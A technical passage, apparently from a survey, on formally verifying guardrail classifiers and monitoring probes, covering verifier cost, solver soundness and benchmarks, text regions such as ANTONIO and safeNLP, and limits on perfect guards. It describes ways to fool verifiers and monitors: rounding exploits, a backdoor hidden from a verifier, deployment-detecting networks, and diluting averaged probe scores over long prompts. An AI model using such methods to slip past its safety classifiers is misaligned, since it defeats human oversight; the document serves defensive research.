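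### The gap to an 8-billion-parameter classifier

A rough calculation shows how far these methods are from checking a guardrail classifier with 8 billion parameters. It assumes:

- 32 layers, vectors with 4,096 entries, 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer, as in Meta's Llama 3 8B model.
- A 100-token prompt in which every token's embedding can vary.
- Feed-forward neurons that cost as much to bound as ReLUs, although Llama's are smooth and harder to bound.
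- 32-bit numbers, and GPUs with 80 GB of memory that perform 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Such a classifier has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers. Its 32 GB of weights fit on one GPU.

The slopes need more memory. Over 100 tokens, the feed-forward layers contain about 46 million neurons. The digit classifier used about 0.37 MB per extra case, or roughly 240 bytes per neuron. At that rate, one case for the large classifier would take 11 GB, so a GPU could hold the weights and only about four cases, instead of thousands. Attention adds about 1.3 billion products of unknowns. Giving each product its own slope, as BuFFeT does, would bring the total to over 300 GB per case. These figures may be too low, given how much memory the small vision transformer needed.

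The time needed to compute a first set of CROWN bounds is more manageable. Each neuron needs two backward passes, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. A pass through the whole model takes about 1.6 × 10¹² operations, at two per weight per token, but the average pass covers only half the layers. The feed-forward neurons therefore need about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which would take about eight and a half days on one GPU or about an hour on two hundred.

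These bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the certified change shrank sharply between one layer and three. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, the certified change at 32 layers would be about a millionth of the distance to the nearest harmful word for the film reviews and about 10⁻¹⁴ of it for the Yelp reviews. For comparison, 32-bit numbers are accurate only to about one part in ten million. Extrapolating from three layers to 32 is very crude, but the gap is so large that BuFFeT's improvement of up to 3.6 times would make little difference.

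Branching could tighten the bounds, but it is hard to estimate how many cases it would need. Even for a small image classifier, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, so more GPUs alone are unlikely to be enough. Exact search would need much tighter bounds or a classifier trained to be verifiable, unless the developer searches only a region that varies in a few directions or checks only the last layers.

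## When can a solver's verdict be trusted?

A certificate is a theorem about a network that computes with exact numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits, so it is a slightly different function. The verifier usually rounds too, and it can contain bugs.

### How rounding can move a score

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a guardrail classifier's score is the sum of four terms: 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact total is 0.8, and the classifier blocks any text that scores above 0.5.

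| Order of addition | Rounding | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 | 100.4 becomes 100, twice | 0 | Allow |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 − 100 | 100.8 becomes 101 | 1 | Block |
| 100 − 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 | None | 0.8 | Block |

A proof that the exact score is above 0.5 would be correct, but a server that adds the numbers in the first order would still let the text through.

Real errors are usually much smaller. A 32-bit number keeps about seven digits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common for running language models, keeps only two or three, but GPUs usually add the products at higher precision. The order of addition does vary in practice, because a GPU splits long sums among parallel threads, and the split can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of requests the server is handling at once.

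Many developers also quantise their models, which means rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. If each of the 4,096 weights in a head moves by up to 0.001, and the vector's entries lie between −1 and 1, the score can move by up to 4.1. A certificate for the original weights doesn't cover the quantised network, so the developer should give the verifier the quantised weights. Rounding during the computation is harder to handle because it depends on how the server runs the network.

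### Attacks on verified networks

An attacker can search for inputs where even a tiny rounding error matters. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this to the MIP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues in three steps:

1. Take an image that the verifier certifies, and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the classifier closest to an error.
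3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding pushes the running network into a wrong answer.

The test covered 64 images and five methods of computing the same network, all included in the standard software library PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 used a fast but less accurate GPU algorithm, and eight used plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

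The attack worked only very close to the decision boundary, and never when the running network's margin for the right answer was above 0.00032 before the third step. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but, because its bounds are looser, none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for them. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network by hand for which CROWN did issue a false certificate. They noted that multiplying such a network's output by 10⁷ would turn the rounding error into a normal-looking difference in scores.

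Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the same verifier with a network designed to exploit its rounding. One neuron adds a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1, which gives 1. If the solver adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, because ω is at least 2⁵⁴ and 64-bit floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. They tested 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers. Every version had counterexamples, but all three solvers reported UNSAT every time.

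Zombori and colleagues then used this neuron to add a backdoor to a digit classifier, triggered by a slightly bright top-left pixel. The verifier misses it completely. The huge weights would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread ω over 20 layers with weights of about 6.5 each. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack, though they expect that others exist. A regulator checking a vendor's classifier has more reason to worry about such an attack than a developer checking its own.

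A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors with directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, adding the terms in the first order gives bounds of 0 and 2, which contain the exact score of 0.8. But if the verifier cancels 100 and −100 first, both bounds are 0.8. These bounds are correct for exact arithmetic but exclude the 0 that a server using the first order would output.

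*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, shows how an attacker can exploit this gap. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answers only in certain deployments. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested, including those whose bounds are provably sound for exact arithmetic. Directed rounding therefore protects a deployed network only if the bounds also cover the way the server computes.

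### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once requiring a counterexample to break the property exactly when they reran it and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track, along with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues for the same tools. The counts include SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

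| Tool | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 2025, the tolerance raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. It let more counterexamples count as valid, and a valid counterexample means that any certificate for the same instance is wrong. All 433 additional errors were certificates that the stricter scoring had accepted, and most came from SobolBox.

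Some of those certificates may have been correct. If the lowest score in a region is 0.5000005, the score does stay above 0.5, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept the lowest-scoring input as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the region, and the organisers rerun it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's certificate.

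The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with those for 2025 because the benchmarks also changed. The worst result in 2026 was 955 errors, from an early prototype called Agate.

### Hidden counterexamples

Comparing tools exposes a false certificate only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou certified every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no tool had found a counterexample. The certificates later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

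*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) made false certificates easier to catch by training networks with known counterexamples. The training pushes a network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin, while adversarial training removes other misclassifications that an attack could find. The benchmark kept a planted counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any certificate for an instance containing one of them must be false.

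The original benchmark also includes ordinary instances, so that developers cannot assume every instance has a counterexample. But every instance in the version used in the 2025 competition has one.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and three gave false certificates. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 instances with hidden counterexamples on three of the networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false certificates for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image. Both tools relied on the same library, which was written as if the patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code.

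A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still be unsound, because the benchmark's networks have at most 75 inputs and reveal only the bugs they trigger. Another competition benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers, half solvable and half not, so it can also expose false reports of a counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) also uses instances where the property is known to hold.

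### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can output a proof for each certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. This can confirm the verifier's answer on a new case, which testing it on known cases cannot do. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou produces these proofs. Each proof is the tree of case splits, with a contradiction for every closed case.

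To prove that s never exceeds 2.5 in the two-neuron network from earlier, the search derives a contradiction in each of three cases. With both neurons on, the constraints are s = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and s > 2.5. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so s ≤ 2, which contradicts s > 2.5. The proof stores the multiplier, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker also confirms that the cases together cover every possibility.

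If a rounding error has made the verifier wrongly report UNSAT, the check fails for at least one case and the user gets a warning. This works only if the checker's own arithmetic is reliable. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so its checker makes no rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs. The checker is written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that the checker itself is correct.

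Proofs make verification slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that they use a lot of memory and that verifiers have to turn off some optimisations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents a method that reduces proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and proof-checking time by 30% to 88%.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a shorter proof format that works with several verifiers. The format records only which neurons are on or off in each closed case. The checker rebuilds the constraints for that case and uses a linear-program solver to confirm that they have no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN.

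The proof checker was tested on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to 1.7 million parameters. It confirmed 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% of those from another. On 54 problems that Marabou had verified, the slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

With the short format, the checker relies on the linear-program solver being correct. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. That would help with ordinary bugs, but the network built by Zombori and colleagues made three solvers return wrong verdicts. Exact fractions would be safer for a network from an untrusted source.

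The competition does not yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, although its organisers call this a long-term goal. Even a checked proof applies only to exact arithmetic unless the constraints allow for rounding on the server.

### What is practical for a served classifier

Tests on the production system can confirm a counterexample but not a certificate. The developer can run the counterexample there, ideally on every type of hardware in use and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. If the failure appears, it doesn't matter whether the solver made rounding errors. If it appears on only some machines, the developer still learns that the score can come very close to the threshold.

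A safety margin is the most practical protection for certificates. The developer proves that the score stays above τ + m instead of just τ, where m is at least as large as the possible rounding error. For a linear head with n inputs, standard error analysis bounds that error by roughly

n · u · (|w₁Φ₁| + … + |wₙΦₙ|),

where u is the relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds for any order of addition. With 4,096 inputs, and a sum in brackets that never exceeds 50 in the region, a margin of about 0.012 is enough. This applies to the score before the sigmoid and covers only the head's own arithmetic.

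Worst-case error bounds of this kind would grow from layer to layer across a whole backbone and soon become useless. The developer could instead measure how far production scores differ from those from a high-precision run and choose a margin several times larger. This is a sensible precaution for an ordinary classifier, but not a proof. Jia and Rinard warn that a malicious network could amplify its rounding errors beyond any such margin.

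They also suggest quantising the whole computation so that the verifier and the server get identical results, because integers add up to the same total in any order. This would work well for a small head, but a transformer's softmax and normalisation usually still run in floating point.

Proof checking is also realistic only for small parts of the system. The checker from Duong and colleagues supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and they tested it on networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons. A probe with a few ReLU layers could fit within those limits, but a transformer backbone could not.

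## Which texts should the search cover, and what has it proved about small classifiers?

A solver's result applies only to the region it searched, even if the result is robust to rounding errors and passes a proof check. For text, there is no obvious region to search, because there are far too many possible strings and no formal definition of "harmful" to identify the ones a guardrail classifier should block. Researchers have therefore settled for regions that they can define exactly and that contain at least some of the texts they care about.

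| Region | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution list | Every text that a fixed list of word or character swaps can produce | Omits freer rewording, and some swaps change the meaning |
| Small ball or cube around an embedding | Every vector within a set distance of one text's vector | Rarely contains a second sentence |
| Box around paraphrases | Every vector in the smallest box that holds a sentence and some rewordings of it | Can contain vectors that no sentence produces, or sentences that mean something else |

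### Substituting words and characters

A substitution list might let "doctor" become "physician" and "medicine" become "drug". The developer can read the list and judge whether it makes sense, which is hard to do with a region of vectors. But an attacker isn't limited to the list, and a swap that looks harmless can change the meaning in context. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) review this line of work in *NLP Verification* and cite an example from Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) in which replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

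When the list of texts is short, you can run the classifier on every one and don't need a solver. For example, if each word in a 25-word prompt has four substitutes and at most two words change, there are 4,901 possible texts, including the original. A classifier that reads 1,000 texts a second can check them all in about five seconds. The answer is exact and covers the whole system, including the backbone. But if all 25 words can change at once, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ texts, and the same classifier would need over nine million years.

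Two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, used interval bounds to handle large numbers of swap combinations. Both groups bounded the embeddings that the allowed swaps could produce and passed those bounds through the network, so a single calculation covered every combination. Because each word has a fixed embedding, the bounds are certain to contain every allowed text. Both groups also included the bounds in the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues had done for images. Huang and colleagues covered character swaps as well as word swaps.

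Later researchers improved this approach but did not apply it to much larger networks. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues (2021) certified LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, and reduced computation by reusing results for texts that begin the same way. Yibin Wang and colleagues (2023) added a training term that constrains the word embeddings so that the intervals start out narrower. According to Casadio and colleagues, all four groups worked with networks of around 100,000 parameters.

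Randomised smoothing can handle much larger models because it gives up certainty. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the method guarantees that no allowed change to the text could overturn it, with a small chance of error that the developer chooses. The studies that Casadio and colleagues list used between 5,000 and 30,050 copies and error probabilities between 0.1% and 5%, and one covered models with around a billion parameters. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original classifier, so a developer would have to run the classifier many times on every prompt to benefit from it.

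### Boxes around sentence vectors

People change the number and order of the words when they reword sentences, and a list of swaps for each position can't describe those changes. An alternative is to define the region in terms of the single vector that the backbone produces for the whole sentence.

For images, the search usually covers a small ball or cube around one example. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, call the same approach to text "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Very few vectors correspond to a sentence, so a ball small enough to certify is unlikely to contain any sentence except the one at its centre. Their tool instead generates slightly edited and paraphrased versions of a sentence, computes a vector for each, and finds the smallest box that contains them all.

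A toy example shows the main difficulty with boxes. Suppose three paraphrases have the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the head's score is x₁ + x₂, which should stay above 0.5. All three score 1. The smallest box around them is the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the corner (0, 0) scores 0. The solver therefore reports SAT, although there may be no sentence near that corner.

The smallest convex region around the three vectors is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every point on it scores 1, so the property holds there. Casadio and colleagues rule out this shape because the computation needed to find its boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A MIP solver could avoid computing the boundary, because linear constraints can define the point as a weighted average of the paraphrases' vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. But most verification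 tools take a box as input, so ANTONIO rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most. In the example, rotating them by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment.

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between vectors and meanings. The gap weakens both counterexamples, which may be vectors that no sentence produces, and certificates, which may cover sentences that belong to the other class. The only sentences certain to lie in the box are the ones used to draw it, and the developer could run the classifier on those directly. A certificate is therefore useful only if the box also contains sentences nobody has tested.

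### Two small safety classifiers

Casadio and colleagues tested these regions on two safety tasks. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since some laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. Its dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences, and the researchers counted 3,400 of them as such questions, including the ambiguous ones. The other detects medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries from Reddit.

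Sentence-BERT, a language model with 22 million parameters, turned each sentence into a vector, which the researchers compressed to 30 numbers. The classifier on top had 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of about 4,000 parameters. The researchers gave only this small network to the verifier. The baseline versions were right on 93.6% of the identity test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

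The researchers used the verifier to check whether the classifier gives every vector in a region the safety-relevant label. For a filter, a proof of this rules out misses inside the region but not false alarms, which they considered tolerable.

The table compares four kinds of region. "Certified" is the share of regions that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could verify. "Rewordings inside" is the share of automatically reworded sentences that fall in at least one region, certified or not.

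| Region | Identity: certified | Identity: rewordings inside | Medical: certified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box around the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes, ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Boxes around edits or paraphrases | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

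The small cubes have the best results in the certified columns, but for the medical classifier they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. This is not surprising, because making a 30-dimensional cube ten times narrower divides its volume by 10³⁰. The large box contains more rewordings, but ERAN could not certify it, even though ANTONIO had already trimmed it to exclude every known sentence from the other class. Splitting the class into as many as 250 clusters, each with its own box, raised the certified share to at most 4.1%.

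On the medical task, the paraphrase boxes contain about as many rewordings as the wider cubes, yet ERAN certified ten times as many of the boxes. The boxes are also about 200 times larger by volume on average, so the improvement comes from their shape rather than from a smaller size. The coverage figures for the boxes are probably too high, because the same kinds of automatic edit produced both the boxes and many of the test sentences, whereas a person trying to evade the filter would write more freely.

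Marabou, a complete verifier, certified more boxes than ERAN. For the baseline network on the medical data, Marabou certified 66.8% of the boxes around sentences with a repeated character, compared with 48.7% for ERAN, and 61.6% of the paraphrase boxes, compared with 50.1%. For the identity classifier, Marabou certified 11.7% of the boxes around word edits, and ERAN 1.8%. ERAN therefore failed to prove many properties that were true, as also happened with the image classifiers that Salman and colleagues studied.

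### Training against the worst point in each box

Casadio and colleagues then retrained the classifiers in three ways. The simplest added reworded sentences to the training data. The other two used adversarial training, in which a gradient attack searches a region for the worst point and training corrects the network there. One searched the ±0.05 cubes, and the other searched the boxes. The certified shares below come from Marabou and are for word-edit boxes on the identity task and paraphrase boxes on the medical task.

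| Training | Identity: certified | Identity: test accuracy | Medical: certified | Medical: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.7% | 93.6% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| Extra reworded sentences | 11.3% | 94.6% | 38.2% | 93.2% |
| Attacks within cubes | 41.9% | 92.2% | 66.2% | 95.0% |
| Attacks within boxes | 45.1% | 92.4% | 82.2% | 93.5% |

Adding training sentences did not help with certification, and on the medical task it made the results much worse. Training on more examples constrains the network's answers at those points but not between them. Attacking within the boxes during training helped a great deal and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than certified training lowered the accuracy of the image classifiers in the 2026 competition.

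The results only partly support the researchers' explanation that this comes from the semantic information in the boxes. On the identity task, training within plain cubes gave most of the improvement, but training within character-edit boxes was clearly better when Marabou checked boxes of that kind. It certified 30% to 46% of them, compared with 20% to 33% after cube training. On the medical task, Marabou certified 79% to 81% of character-edit boxes after cube training and 81% to 83% after paraphrase-box training, while the gap on paraphrase boxes was the 16 points in the table. When ERAN checked the medical boxes, cube training did slightly better on every set.

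The researchers also compared verifiers on that last combination. α,β-CROWN certified 88.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. α,β-CROWN and Marabou are both complete on ReLU networks and would give the same results with unlimited time, so the gap between them presumably comes from time-outs. CORA certified 55.7% when it used zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are symmetrical regions with slanted sides that fit the sentences more closely.

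### Do the boxes hold the right sentences?

The quality of a box depends on the paraphrases used to build it, and machines often paraphrase badly. In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, to reword the sentences. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and reworded a question about a missed period to suggest that the user had misplaced it. Two annotators judged 50 of Vicuna's rewordings for each task. On the identity task, one thought the original label still applied to 78% of them, and the other thought it applied to 70%. On the medical task, the figures were 88% and 74%. The annotators often disagreed about which rewordings were wrong, so even people don't judge this consistently.

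The researchers filtered out rewordings whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. They then drew new boxes, retrained the classifiers and ran Marabou again. It certified 73.5% of the medical boxes, which contained 70.6% of 15,530 reworded queries. For the identity task, it certified 21.9% of the boxes, which contained 21.7% of 44,013 rewordings. The identity dataset includes many odd ways of asking the same question, which may explain why that task is so much harder.

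Larger backbones made certification harder. With vectors from a model of 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou certified at most 24.9% of the medical boxes and 11.6% of the identity boxes. The boxes from the larger models had over 10⁵⁰ times the volume of those from the 22-million-parameter model. If this pattern continues, certification will be harder still for guardrail classifiers built on modern language models, whose final vectors also have thousands of entries instead of 30. Researchers have nonetheless tried similar regions in the last hidden layer of such models, which the next section covers.

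The researchers measured how often a certified box covers the wrong sentences by checking each box for known sentences from the other class. They found none in the medical boxes. On the identity task, at most 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained one, but only about 744 of the 3,400 were certified, so the rate among certified boxes was closer to 0.4%. One such sentence was "You a chump", which was inside a box of questions about being a robot. These rates are minimums, because they count only sentences from the dataset and automatic edits of them.

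Casadio and colleagues propose placing a verified classifier in front of a chatbot and sending the prompts it flags to a tightly controlled system. They also suggest checking at run time whether a prompt's vector falls inside a verified box. But a developer who runs that check could simply block every prompt in the box, which would give the same guarantee without a neural network or a solver. The certificate is more useful as a test of a classifier that also has to work outside the boxes. A high certified share suggests that training has made the classifier behave consistently around the examples, while a counterexample shows where it has not.

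### The safeNLP results

The same researchers turned this work into safeNLP, a benchmark for the verification competition. It has two networks, one for each task, both trained against attacks within the boxes. The benchmark's 1,080 specifications each consist of one of the networks and a box in its 30-dimensional input space, with a limit of 20 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for 2025, under the scoring that allowed no tolerance for rounding:

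| Tool | Certificates | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 0 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 0 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 0 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 21 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance, as it did again in 2026. The benchmark is therefore easy for the best tool, and a head of this size is well within reach of exact search. The result for the classifiers themselves is less comforting, since 60% of the boxes contain a counterexample despite the adversarial training. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, however, and the competition does not ask for a sentence that produces it. The 647 counterexamples could correspond to many real failures or to very few.

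The top five tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples, but the number of certificates they produced ranged from 331 to 433. On these networks, finding a counterexample was easier than proving that none exists.

SobolBox, the sampling tool, found only a third as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. It also reported 795 certificates, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Given the 647 counterexamples, at most 433 certificates can be true, so at least 362 of SobolBox's must conflict with a counterexample. The strict scoring penalised only 21 answers, probably because many counterexamples break the property by a margin so small that rounding can hide it. A developer who relied on this kind of sampling would have wrongly judged hundreds of boxes safe, or at best missed how close they were to failing.

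### Properties that cover every input

The regions described so far all surround known examples. A global property holds for every input the network can receive, so nobody has to choose examples. Chen and colleagues (2021) trained security classifiers with proved global properties such as monotonicity, meaning that increasing a particular feature never lowers the score. A developer might require that adding links to a message can never lower its spam score.

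A solver can check monotonicity by encoding two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same input, except that one feature is larger in the second, and the solver looks for a case where the second score is lower. For example, the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) might be required never to fall as x₁ rises. With x₂ = −3, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0 to −1, so the property is false. But if x₂ can't go below −1, the first ReLU is on whenever the second is, so its increase offsets the second's and the property holds for all allowed inputs.

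Verification tools can already solve some small global problems. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, where the property must hold for every state within stated limits. The networks have two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

Monotonicity makes sense for the number of links in a message because a larger number has a clear meaning. An entry in a sentence vector usually has no such meaning, so it is unclear which way the score should move when the entry increases. Welbl and colleagues (2020) found a similar property for text, that a model should not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. They certified this property with interval bounds. It covers every possible deletion from a given text, but the developer still has to supply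 the text.

### Could any filter be perfect?

Even with a better region, "harmful" is still an imprecise term. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask what would be possible if someone defined it precisely. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and a model's output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. An exact guard blocks all forbidden outputs and no others.

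Their main theorem applies to a model that could produce any finite string:

- An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.
- If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. Any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and any guard that passes all permitted outputs also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

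The proof of the first part runs in both directions. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a given string by searching for a prompt and a random seed that make the model produce it, then checking the guard's verdict. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string. For the second part, if a guard for an undecidable policy made only finitely many mistakes, a finite list of exceptions could correct them. The result would be an exact guard, which the first part rules out.

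A policy that bans certain phrases is decidable, but one that bans programs that would perform a harmful action when run is not, because no algorithm can determine from the text of every program whether it would do so. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor could still enforce such a policy exactly while the program runs, provided it observes every action and can block each harmful one before it happens.

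The theorem does not apply to a model with a limit on the length of its output. Such a model can produce only finitely many strings, so the set of forbidden ones is finite and therefore decidable. An exact guard exists, if only as a lookup table. For outputs of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would have to cover about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings. If the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every limit. The guard for a particular limit may still be available, and may even take little computation to run.

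The theorem also doesn't imply that guards make frequent mistakes. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings has more than 99.9% of the probability, and the same is true of any other threshold below 100%. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Building it requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can determine this for every finite set. A guard that lets some forbidden outputs through can have a low average error and still fail against an attacker, who will look for those outputs.

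Exact search over a network's weights instead checks whether one particular network keeps its score above a threshold throughout a stated region. For a ReLU network and a box, a complete verifier can always determine this, given enough time. The theorem therefore does not limit certificates like those for safeNLP, which check the classifier's score throughout a box, not whether the classifier matches a definition of harm.

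## What can be proved from the last layer of a guardrail or monitor?

The safeNLP classifiers had 128 ReLUs, so checking them required a solver. Many guardrail classifiers and probes end in a simpler step, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. If the region is a set of vectors entering that step, one formula gives the exact worst case. The calculation doesn't involve the backbone, so the backbone can be any size. Kezins and colleagues used this method to analyse three guardrail classifiers, one with 8 billion parameters. The hard part is working out what the result means for actual texts.

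### A worst case without a solver

The sigmoid always increases, so the head flags a text exactly when z = w·x + b is above a fixed threshold, where x is the backbone's vector. Suppose the region is a box in which each entry xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lowest possible z is then the interval bound described earlier:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ) + b

That bound is exact here because each entry appears in only one term of the sum, though it was loose for the two-neuron network. Computing it for a vector with 4,096 entries takes 8,192 multiplications.

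There is a similar formula for a ball, the set of vectors within a distance ε of some vector x₀. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, so the worst point has

z_min = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

In a small example, w = (2, −1), b = 0, and a text is flagged if z is above 0. Two known harmful prompts have the vectors (0.5, 0) and (1, 1.5). They score 1 and 0.5, so the classifier catches both. In the smallest box around them, the first entry ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 1.5. The worst corner of this box, (0.5, 1.5), scores −0.5, so the verdict is SAT even though neither prompt gets through.

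A tighter region would be the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the samples. Every point in it is a weighted average of the samples, and because the head is linear, the point's z is the same weighted average of their z values. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the minimum is always at a sample. In the example, every point on the line between the two vectors scores between 0.5 and 1. Running the classifier on the samples already proves the property for the whole hull, so a separate certificate adds nothing.

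So a solver can return SAT on a box only if a sample fails, which ordinary testing would show, or if all the counterexamples lie in the part of the box outside the hull.

### The same formulas for probes

Cunningham and colleagues describe a linear probe that computes σ(z) at each token, where z = w·ψ + b and ψ can join activations from several layers into one vector. They average z over 16 tokens during training and use a running average when the probe is deployed. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the closed form still gives the worst average over a box of activations.

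The probe, however, is only the first stage of the production system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final z is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. A certificate for the probe would prove that an exchange reaches the second stage, but not that the system refuses it. The second classifier has its own backbone, so a box of Sonnet's activations does not bound its score.

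Averaging over a whole prompt has another weakness. If 10 harmful tokens have a z of 5 and 990 harmless ones have a z of −1, the mean is −0.94 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. Kramár and colleagues designed probes for Gemini partly to stop long prompts from diluting the signal in this way. The better-performing designs are also harder to analyse:

| Probe | How it reaches a score | What finding the worst case takes |
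|---|---|---|
| Linear | Averages w·x over the tokens | Closed form |
| Moving average | Takes the highest running average of w·x | A linear program |
| MLP | Applies ReLU layers at each token, then averages | MIP or branch and bound |
| MultiMax | Applies ReLU layers, then takes the highest token score for each head | MIP or branch and bound |
| Attention | Applies ReLU layers, then a softmax-weighted average | Bounds on exponentials and products, as for transformers |

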